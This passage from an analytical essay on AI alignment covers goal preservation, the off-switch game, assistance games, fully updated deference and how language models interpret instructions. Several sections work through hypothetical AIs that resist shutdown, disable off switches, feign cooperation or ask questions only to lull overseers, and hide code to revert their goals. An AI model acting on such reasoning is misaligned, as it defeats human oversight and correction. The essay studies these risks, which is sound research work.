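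In *Superintelligence 12*, a LessWrong reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that anyone who knows how to specify "make ten paperclips" should know how to specify the rest. This argument isn't convincing for code written by hand. A test for bent wire can be short, but a test for disturbing the world has to specify whether buying steel or warming the air in the factory counts. The argument is much stronger for a system that learned both phrases from the same body of text, since it probably understands "without killing people" at least as well as it understands "paperclip".

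How exact the builders have to be is also debatable. Danaher quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who share nearly all our values but hardly ever get bored. They might use most of their computing power to replay a single wonderful experience with slightly different colours.

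The alien example shows that one missing value can spoil nearly everything, but some errors do little damage. If the company wants 5,000 clips and its machine aims for 4,900, the company gets 98% of what it wanted. Leaving out "don't kill anyone" could be disastrous. Bensinger treats friendliness as all or nothing, and says that a half-good machine editing its own morality is at least as likely to get worse as better. He doesn't establish this second claim, which depends partly on how such a machine would revise its goals on reflection.

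Some errors would also leave the builders with a machine that doesn't work. The notes in *Superintelligence 12* compare this with satellite navigation. A device given the wrong address guides you efficiently to the wrong place, while one with its wires in the wrong places probably won't guide you anywhere. The paperclip disaster needs the first kind of error, which ruins the goal but leaves the machine's planning intact. Builders could make either kind, but a broken machine is much easier to notice.

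They might also get help from other machines. A commenter on Bensinger's essay suggested keeping an AI confined and asking it how to build a friendly one. Another replied that if you can trust its answer, it must already be friendly. The first said people could check the answer instead of trusting it. The second objected that a machine able to design a friendly AI could also predict how people would react to each design, and choose the one that led them to serve its goals.

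Nesov sees a similar difficulty in using one AI to oversee the construction of a better one. To detect that the new machine has the wrong motives, the overseer may have to be strong enough to be dangerous itself. Still, he accepts that alignment could be easy if people can keep each AI aligned while it helps them check a slightly more capable successor. He thinks trying this with machines that could destroy humanity would be a bad idea until people understand much better what they are doing.

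## Would a superintelligence correct a goal it recognised as a mistake?

A superintelligence that recognised a mistake in its goal would correct it only if it wanted to. Its builders might hope that it would notice a wrong motive they had overlooked. It could read the company's emails, see that its programmers had left "that somebody can use" out of its goal, and agree that this was a mistake. If it could also rewrite its own code, it would be able to add the missing words.

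### Why it would keep the wrong goal

The standard answer, from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom, is that it wouldn't. An agent considering a new goal needs some standard for comparing it with the old one, and until its goal changes, its only standard is the old goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and in most situations the answer is the paperclip goal.

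Suppose the clip-counting machine learns that its managers meant 5,000 clips. If it keeps its goal, it has a 90% chance of escaping their control and making a trillion clips, and a 10% chance that they switch it off before it makes any. If it adopts their goal, it will make exactly 5,000. The expected numbers of clips are

keep the old goal: 0.9 × 1,000,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000,000,000

adopt the managers' goal: 5,000

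so it keeps the old goal. It would do so even if its chance of escape were one in 100 million, because that still gives an average of 10,000 clips. Knowing that the programmers made a mistake doesn't change either number. The managers would score the two options the other way round, but the machine would use their scoring only if it already shared their goal.

A machine whose goal depends on its creators' intentions has no mistaken goal to correct. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the agent finds a proof, it changes its plans but keeps its goal. The question is harder for a machine whose goal doesn't refer to its creators' intentions. Several writers think that even this machine might change its goal.

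### A machine that repairs its own design

Loosemore objects that the single-minded machine knows its reasoning can fail but treats its conclusions as final. In his 2014 paper, he predicts that such a machine would immediately detect the contradiction and modify itself to become safe. It would look for a design that takes as much context as possible into account, and would make the code that checks its plans with the programmers as secure as it could. In the longer version, he more cautiously expects the machine to make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer".

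A paperclip maximiser has a reason to repair its reasoning, since bad reasoning would leave it with fewer paperclips. But *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* points out that a machine can be humble about its logical beliefs without treating its goal, even a fuzzy one, as something that could be wrong. The paper's example is a machine whose goal is to bring people's brain chemistry as close as possible to a sample state. Its programmers might convince it that it had measured somebody's brain badly, but not that the sample was the wrong target, because it judges targets by the sample. Fixing every reasoning error on Loosemore's list would only make it better at matching the sample.

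The design that Loosemore recommends, swarm relaxation, is more promising than his prediction, because it relies on many weak constraints instead of a single goal statement. How much protection this gives depends on whether the constraints go wrong separately. Suppose three constraints each misjudge 10% of new cases, and the system goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

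3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. With a hundred such constraints, the chance of a wrong majority is practically zero. But if they all misjudge the same cases, it stays at 10% however many there are. Constraints that a system learns from the same examples could easily fail together. Two of the three paperclip detectors described earlier accept a close-up of a miniature clip, so a majority vote would accept it too.

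In a comment on LessWrong, Loosemore admitted that his paper gave too little detail about swarm relaxation to explain how such a system would correct itself. His design might make a bad goal less likely, which would be valuable, but it gives a machine that already has a bad goal no reason to rebuild itself that way.

### Inheriting a goal from its makers

Petersen's argument from coherence didn't explain why the creators' wishes should outweigh everything else the machine knows. He tries to fill this gap, starting with coherence over time. He borrows a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She also knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so to carry out her plan she has to plot against herself,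 perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment.

Petersen thinks that a coherent agent cooperates with its future selves on a plan, while Hortense is in conflict with hers. Software that can copy itself has no clear line between its future selves and its descendants. A shared goal links such agents in a chain, which Bostrom calls a "teleological thread".

Petersen then argues that a machine that shapes its successors to pursue its goals must see that its designers shaped it to pursue theirs. He concludes that learning what they wanted is highly relevant to learning its own goal, and may be the same thing. Since the machine can guess why people want paperclips, it would settle on making useful ones. He also imagines a mad scientist who builds the machine to take revenge on her first boss at an office supply store. The machine would see that she has predecessors too, and that her goals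 aren't sharply separate from other people's. It would end up trying to make everybody's goals cohere, which he thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

This argument makes ingenious use of goal preservation, which usually counts against the critics. Its weak point is the assumption that an agent that cares about its successors' goals will also care about its designers' goals. A paperclip maximiser cares what its successors want because they will affect how many paperclips exist, but what its designers wanted has no such effect on the future. Similarly, a woman may care a great deal whether her children carry out her will without wanting to live as her grandmother hoped.

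Petersen could answer that his machine hasn't settled on a goal yet, so it can't use the number of paperclips to decide whose wishes matter. That seems right, and it makes the designers' wishes good evidence about the goal. But the machine's training scores could also be good evidence, and coherence alone doesn't determine how much weight each should have.

He concedes that if somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, including its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble". He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. Even an ethical superintelligence might not make the paperclips the office-supply company ordered, since a machine that reconciled everybody's goals could decide that the world had enough.

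### Stepping back from the goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". A machine would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They think a general intelligence could also reflect on its goals and revise them on ethical grounds, as people sometimes do.

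Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the disaster stories, such a program realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have either thought, it must consider the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think any line between the thoughts it can and can't have looks arbitrary.

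Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could consider these thoughts, because people can, but considering a thought doesn't mean accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. He says the same of the claim that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" when the agent measures utility only in games won. That claim is false because killing everyone has exactly zero utility if the number of wins stays the same.

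His reply also suggests where to draw the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. Thinking about its electricity supply helps the program win more games, whereas giving up the aim of winning usually doesn't. A program that stepped outside the game only when this led to more wins could easily consider its electricity supply while refusing to give up the aim of winning.

This depends on reading "utility" as the program's own measure of value, and Müller and Cannon presumably mean something more objective. Häggström also considers the objective reading. He argues that the program could work out that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and still do it, because it cares about Go and not the commandments. He thinks moral knowledge would stop it only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them.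 He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but philosophers dispute all three parts and he doesn't rule it out.

Häggström also admits that some of his reasoning is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. But this answer assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true.

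Müller and Cannon's evidence doesn't settle the question either. People revise their goals on reflection, which shows that a general intelligence can. But people start with many competing concerns, including sympathy for others, and a mind without such concerns might have nothing to revise its goal towards.

Even if they are right, a machine that discovered the moral truth wouldn't necessarily do what its creators wanted. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom raised, that the true morality might require maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for this, so it would kill us.

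### Changing a goal that others can see

The opening calculation assumed that the machine could keep its goal and still have a good chance of escape. That may be false if the managers can read its code. Suppose they will certainly switch off a machine that wants only paperclips, but will leave it running if it also cares about the managers. If the machine expects to make 100 billion clips when left running and none when switched off, then changing its goal is the better choice by the standard of its old goal.

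Miller and colleagues explain that keeping the old goal while behaving as if it had the new one won't work for the machine if other agents can observe the goal itself, at least in part. To have reason to change its goal, the machine must also care how those agents treat it and expect the change to serve its old goal better.

They tell a story about a machine of roughly human-level intelligence whose programmers are afraid of it. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that its future self would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off. It also considers pretending to change, but decides the programmers would be too likely to catch it. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it changes the weights to a third each for paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity,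 and makes its code easier to read. By the time it has the power to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

This is the most encouraging route to a better goal because it doesn't require the machine to admit that anything was wrong with the old one. But it works only if the change happens early. Miller and colleagues say that a machine that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably keep its goal. They also point out that the machine could serve its old goal better by deceiving people, perhaps by hiding a program that would later switch it back. In their story, the reformed machine uses a lot of computing power to look for such a program.

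Nor does the change have to favour the creators, since it favours whoever can see the goal and has the power to do something about it. Häggström imagines a still more powerful AI that orders a paperclip maximiser to start caring about ecosystems. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine obeys, because that leads to more paperclips. (He adds that the example seems to fail under functional decision theory, a newer account of rational choice intended partly to make agents resist this sort of blackmail.)

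A series of bargains can take a machine even further from its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree because they judge that, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks would more than make up for the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has now changed its goal twice, voluntarily and without anyone asking what its human creators meant, and it wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by adding a rule to the shared goal against any later change that its original goal would count as a loss.

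### Agents that work out what their goals are

In most of these examples the machine knows exactly what its goal is. Häggström thinks people change their goals so readily partly because they don't know their own goals this well, and have to try out different aims until one seems to fit. Language models may be more like people in this respect. Training leaves their tendencies in the weights, and neither the developers nor the model has a complete list of them.

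Some people who work on alignment now expect agents built on language models to start reasoning about their goals, because an agent that spends days on a project has to keep checking whether each task still serves a larger purpose. If the company wants 5,000 clips, the agent should stop looking for new suppliers once it has enough wire. The same habit could lead it to ask why it follows the company's instructions at all. This is consistent with the argument about goal preservation, because the agent is trying to find out what its goal is, not considering whether to replace a goal it knows it has. It has a reason to find out, since an agent that misunderstands its goal is likely to pursue it badly.

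Thinking about a goal needn't change it, as in Sotala's comparison with hunger, but it can lead someone to act against it. Hunger strikers, for example, still feel hungry but refuse food because of aims they have thought about. Training discourages agents from abandoning tasks halfway through, and developers can monitor the reasoning that a model writes down. But training only discourages digressions that occur during training, so a much longer task could lead an agent to thoughts that nobody had discouraged.

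If the agent has a lasting memory, it could also record its conclusion and act on it from then on. Once it believed it knew its goal, it would have the usual reason to stop its future self from changing that goal. An interpretation it reached early, and perhaps carelessly, could become permanent.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing a machine's changing goal as a path that might end at any of several stable points. Builders would then need to start the machine close enough to a good stable point. If a language model already tends to do what its developers meant, reflection could help it do so more consistently. For instance, it might notice that it had been counting clips too small to hold paper, and stop counting them.

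But an agent that studies itself carefully could also conclude that it has some other goal. Suppose it looks back over 1,000 training tasks. In 980 of them, it did what its developers meant, and the people grading it approved. In the other 20, it did something the developers hadn't meant, and the graders still approved. "I try to win approval" fits all 1,000 tasks, while "I do what my developers mean" fits only 980. The critics count on a superintelligence to find the best-supported answer to any question, and the best-supported answer here is that its goal is to win approval.

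The agent could instead see those 20 tasks as lapses and resolve to do better, as a man might when he realises he has been flattering his boss. But it would see them as lapses only if it already cared more about what its developers meant than about winning approval.

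## When does a system gain by asking people what they meant?

An agent that isn't sure what its goal requires can ask the people who gave it the goal, rather than work it out from its own training record. But answering takes their time and they may be wrong, so whether asking is worthwhile depends on how their answer could change what the agent does.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the managers have told the machine to make paperclips from whatever steel is on the site. It runs out of wire and considers melting down the warehouse shelving. If the managers meant to include the shelving, the plan is worth 10 to them. If they didn't, it is worth −100, because they need the shelving to store their stock. The machine's score is whatever the plan is worth to the managers, and it assigns a 95% probability to their having meant to include the shelving.

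Call the plan's worth U, and write E for an average weighted by probability. If the machine goes ahead without asking, it can expect

E[U] = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5.

Leaving the shelving alone scores 0, so going ahead is the better of the two. If the machine asks first and the managers answer correctly, it will melt the shelving only when that is worth 10 to them. It then gets the larger of U and 0:

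E[max(U, 0)] = 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

A free question with a correct answer can never lower the expected score. Whatever the managers meant, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so the same is true of the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The two sides are equal only when no answer could improve the machine's choice.

If the machine would otherwise go ahead, its gain from asking is the probability of the bad outcome multiplied by the size of the loss, which here is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The better the machine understands the managers, the less it gains by asking. At 99.9% confidence the gain is only 0.1, and the disruption of interrupting a manager could easily outweigh that. This is a problem for the view that a superintelligence would consult its creators. Higher stakes can offset the effect. If the bad outcome were worth −5,000, the gain at 99.9% confidence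 would be 5 again.

The managers may also make mistakes. Suppose that with probability *e* they give the wrong answer, approving a bad plan or refusing a good one. At 95% confidence, asking then scores

0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.05 × e × (−100) = 9.5 − 14.5e,

which beats 4.5 only while *e* is below about 0.34.

| | 95% confident | 99.9% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead without asking | 4.5 | 9.89 |
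| Ask first, with a correct answer | 9.5 | 9.99 |
| Gain from asking | 5 | 0.1 |
| Error rate above which asking doesn't pay | about 0.34 | about 0.01 |

The kind of mistakes the managers make also matters. If they catch every bad plan, the machine gains by asking at 95% confidence, even if they wrongly refuse half of the good ones. If they approve everything, the machine scores 4.5 by asking, the same as it would have scored without them.

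All of this assumes that a plan's score is its value to the managers. The clip-counting machine didn't change its plans when it learned from the managers' emails what they meant, and their answer about the shelving wouldn't change them either, so it gains nothing by asking what they meant. It might still gain by asking them about other things, such as where the spare steel is. Doubt about what its creators meant gives a machine a reason to ask them only if its goal already depends on what they meant.

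### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot has three choices. It can carry out its plan and bypass the person, perhaps by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which scores 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows what the plan is worth.

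A rational person presses the switch only if the plan is bad for her, so waiting scores max(U, 0). The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is the smaller of two amounts, what it expects to gain from good plans and what it expects to lose from bad ones. For the shelving plan that is

min(0.95 × 10, 0.05 × 100) = 5,

the same gain as before. It falls to zero only when the robot is sure whether the plan is good or bad. A robot that takes its score for granted has a reason to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational, because it sees any interruption of a good plan as a mistake.

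The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as information. If lightning, say, switches the robot off at random half the time, waiting scores only 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. The robot does better by protecting itself from lightning while still letting the person switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who choose badly. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't. They model a person who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

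σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot).

The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's good sense. The second part is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Making the robot as unsure as possible makes it less useful. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was sharper when it had more plans to choose from. The paper concludes that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

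### Serving a preference it doesn't know

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, a formal model in which a machine serves a person's preferences without knowing at the start what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general version. The person and the robot receive the same score, but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot should serve her desires without adopting them, so if it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some without wanting any itself.

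In their worked example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only about her own turn, she will make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one staple and one paperclip, worth 1. A robot that expects her to choose this way will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 on her own turn, she gains 4.1 on the robot's. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot allows for this when it interprets her choice.

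This consultation is more cooperative than searching the managers' emails for their intention, because the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. But the robot eventually has to act alone. The paper proves that when no more information is coming, the robot's best policy is to act on its average estimate of what she wants. If it learned from her two staples only that θ was between 0 and ⅓, it would act as if θ were ⅙.

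### The written goal as evidence

Assistance games may be relevant even when programmers type in a goal by hand. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue that a robot should treat even a typed formula as evidence of what its designer wanted. In their example, Alice, an engineer, programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her formula literally may drive straight through it.

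Their method assumes that designers tend to write formulas that work well in the settings they have in mind. The probability that Alice writes a particular formula is proportional to

exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where "exp" is the exponential function and β measures how good she is at designing goals. The robot reasons backwards from the formula she wrote to what she probably wanted. There was no lava in training, so a formula that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignored it. The robot concludes that Alice's formula tells it nothing about lava.

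Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way listeners use context. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". The same reasoning would help with the three paperclip detectors that agreed on every picture of a clip on a desk. A machine using this method would infer that any of the three would have satisfied its builders, and wouldn't rely on the one that gives a gram of miniature clips a score of a million.

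The robot still has to decide how to act on its doubts. If it averages over the possible formulas, it behaves as if it were certain of the average, so the researchers made it choose routes that would turn out well even under the worst formula it considered plausible. In a small simulated world where lava covered 5% of the map, it entered the lava less often than a robot that followed the formula literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier labelled each square as dirt, grass or target before the formula scored it. The literal robot was then quite likely to find some lava labelled as target. The cautious robot had to reason from the labels instead of the raw sensor readings, which made it harder to work out what Alice might have wanted and how uncertain to be about that.

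A robot this cautious avoids anything new, even a giant pot of gold, so the researchers suggest that it ask its designer follow-up questions instead. Their method comes close to the critics' premise that the creators' wishes are the best evidence of what a goal means. The premise is true of this robot because people programmed it to reason that way.

### From toy games to larger ones

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan its own actions, work out what the person wants, and predict how she will respond. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person already knows her own goal to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. The method also works when she isn't perfectly rational. But most games researchers solved in this period had only a handful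 of possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without having seen the plans. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one. With a standard method of reward training, the assistant learned to build little or nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. The new method trains a network to predict the house and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to plan.

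With simulated people, the new assistant cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant can't ask questions in words, so it learns from what people do. If it builds the walls too high and the player breaks one extra block, it removes the other extra blocks.

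The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed correctly, to make learning easier. They warn that this small change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might have meant and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after each one. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's trouble in reading and answering it.

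On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, though it asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did around 6% better than a system that always asked. Language models simulated these users, so real people might be harder to predict. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains models to guess, hedge or ask according to numerical penalties that people set.

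Nguyen-Hien and colleagues distinguish a question's value from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Asking the managers about their taste in music might remove a lot of uncertainty without changing the shelving plan. The researchers also found that asking first often gains nothing when users can easily correct a wrong answer. Asking is therefore more likely to help before a machine melts down shelving, which is hard to restore, than before it drafts a letter, which it can redo after a complaint.

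### When the machine has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the person at the switch is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limit. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide what to do.

The shelving example has the same problem. If the managers' emails reveal what they meant, the machine can score 9.5 by reading them, without anyone's permission. If the managers would answer wrongly one time in ten, asking scores only 8.05, so reading the emails is better. The machine gains from the information, and letting people overrule it is only one way to get that information.

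Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, has made this into a general objection, known as the *Problem of fully updated deference*. A machine that is unsure of its ideal goal may let people shut it down because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. But it would usually do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the goal on its own. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down before it has finished learning.

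Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. That rules out blue and leaves two equally likely theories. Suppose that people left to themselves would achieve 60% of what the machine's goal calls for. The machine's options then score:

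- **Guess between the two theories:** 50%.
- **Let people switch it off:** 60%.
- **Stay on, find out which theory is right, then act:** 100%.

A system does better by switching off than by guessing what people meant, which is the hopeful result that assistance games rely on, but it does better still by staying on. In the essay's darkest version, the machine asks people for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills them all and fills the universe with red paperclips. It consulted its creators and used their answer, but its goal took into account only their wish about colour.

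Designers might try to prevent this by making sure the machine can never resolve its doubts. But if the machine can learn nothing about its goal from people's behaviour, it has no reason to defer to them. It will act on its average estimate, as the robot in the office-supplies example does after the person's turn.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on all three of the original designs, replied to this objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He said that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its builders had assigned the right goal zero probability. Until it was certain, it would act cautiously and ask permission. It would have a reason to ask even about continuing to observe, since people might object to that too, for instance if the machine were blocking a railway line.

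Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't need to be certain. It will stop investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, and it can predict when that will happen. He also expects that any learning rule people can currently write down would leave the machine so far from human values that it would destroy everything they care about. Russell thinks a small error in the machine's final goal could be harmless. If that goal gave people 99.9% of what the right one would, they would still be much better off than without the machine's help.

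The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's view that uncertainty does not make a machine permanently willing to be switched off. E[max(U, 0)] contains no reward for obedience once the machine can get the same information elsewhere. But this is a disaster only if the machine is still wrong after learning everything it can. Russell has a good case that a rule for learning people's wishes is easier to write than a list of them. He compares it to writing a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is probably much simpler, but doubts that anyone knows it. Neither shows how likely a fatal mistake is.

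### A wrong picture of people

A machine that learns from people needs a theory of how their behaviour reflects their wishes, and a bad theory could leave it wrong in the way Yudkowsky fears. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes its writer spending the day writing and rewriting it, frowning and sometimes cursing the keyboard. A machine that assumed people always do what they want might conclude that he enjoys deleting articles.

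The machine can also misjudge how reliable people are. If it thinks the managers give wrong answers 40% of the time, it expects a score of only 3.7 from asking about the shelving, so it goes ahead without them. If they are wrong only 2% of the time, asking would have scored 9.21 on average. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which the machine must use the same choices to infer both a person's tastes and how rationally she pursues them. A strange choice could then reflect an unusual taste or a mistake.

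The Minecraft experiments give some evidence about which theories of human behaviour work. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several ways to predict their actions. Models based on the assumption that people build as efficiently as possible predicted them badly and finished the houses much too quickly. Models that copied the recordings predicted individual moves well but built too slowly. Training with a mixture of the two produced the best assistants. This is encouraging, although a Minecraft player can see a mistake at once and undo it by breaking the block.

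More observation won't always correct a bad theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their method can't be expected to work unless the possibilities the robot considers include something close to what the designer wanted, because evidence can only favour one of those possibilities over another. If a machine considers only three kinds of office supplies as things the managers might want, it will never learn that they want to live, even when they scream. Even with a correct theory, a machine might prefer to change the managers' wishes, as with the memo about needing fewer clips.

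### Asking to look cooperative

Bostrom's warning that a machine might pretend to share its creators' aims applies to questions too. Suppose the clip-counting machine wants to make a trillion clips. If it begins without a word, there is a 50% chance that the managers will notice and switch it off before it has made any. If it first asks them politely how many clips they need, they relax, and the chance falls to 10%. The expected numbers are

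begin at once: 0.5 × 1 trillion = 500 billion

ask, then begin anyway: 0.9 × 1 trillion = 900 billion

so the machine asks. It gains 400 billion clips from the question without making any use of the answer.

A question is therefore weak evidence that a machine cares what people meant. The timing of its questions may be better evidence. A machine that serves the managers' wishes has reason to ask when it is unsure and a mistake would be serious, whether or not anyone is checking, while the clip counter has reason to ask when the managers are suspicious and can still stop it. But a clever clip counter could work out which questions a sincere machine would ask, and ask those. It would also obey the answers for as long as the managers could switch it off.

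Even an insincere question can be useful, because it gives the managers a chance to say no. If the machine can't begin until they approve, and they understand what they are approving, its motive for asking matters much less. The protection then comes from the managers' control over the machine and lasts only as long as that control does.

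## Do language models read vague instructions as intended, and do they ask?

Language models are closer than any earlier system to the machine the critics describe, because they receive goals in ordinary words and have learned from human writing what people usually mean by them. If understanding an instruction is enough to make a machine take it as intended, these models should do so.

Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, expect a current model to interpret a request for paperclips sensibly. They find it hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 counting and recounting the clips it had fetched for a user until it consumed the world. They think the models picked up roughly human goals by imitating people, and that better reasoning hasn't turned them into maximisers. This is a judgement about how models come across in conversation,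 and GPT-5 hadn't been released when they made it. A chatbot that can't make paperclips can do little but write an answer, and a sensible answer would show how it reads the instruction but not much about what it would do if it could make them.

Salib and Goldstein also explain why this might not last. Developers now train models in a second phase that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check. AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way, and often played them with strategies that people found alien, so this training could pull models away from the human habits they started with.

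### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, a contributor to LessWrong, argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values should make Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleagues at MIRI expect alignment to be somewhat easier than they had thought. Others had made this argument before, and the usual reply was the title of Bensinger's essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a powerful AI to be ignorant of human values, and that GPT-4's understanding of those values doesn't show that it cares about them.

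His claim was narrower. He thought MIRI had warned about two problems: producing a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can, and making a machine care about that function. He argued that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first. Anyone can describe an outcome to it and ask whether it is good, and its answer is usually close to what an average human would say. Because the answer is in writing, builders can use it, whereas they couldn't use knowledge buried in a network.

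The man with the Outcome Pump could never finish listing everything he cared about besides his mother's distance from the fire. With GPT-4, he could have described the explosion and asked whether it was an acceptable way to get her out. Barnett asked why MIRI had emphasised the complexity of human values so much if it had never expected them to be hard to supply to an AI.

One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying years earlier that identifying values was the easy part and getting a machine to care about them was roughly ten times harder. Another said that complexity makes the target small, so builders have to aim, and a system's understanding matters only if its design uses it to aim. A third imagined the model's knowledge of human values as 4,000 unlabelled nodes in a network of a trillion, and asked how anyone would connect them to its motives. Barnett replied that nobody has to find the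 nodes, because people can ask the model in English. Asking gets an answer from the model, but it doesn't make a machine act on that answer.

A more awkward objection for Barnett was that the function might fail under pressure. A commenter imagined telling a language model to approve good plans and adding a smarter AI that searches for whatever the model approves. He predicted that the Earth would be turned into "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of text known for making GPT models behave strangely. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who asks it about a hundred harmful plans has only about a 1% chance of ever seeing a mistake. An AI that tries a million harmful plans will find about

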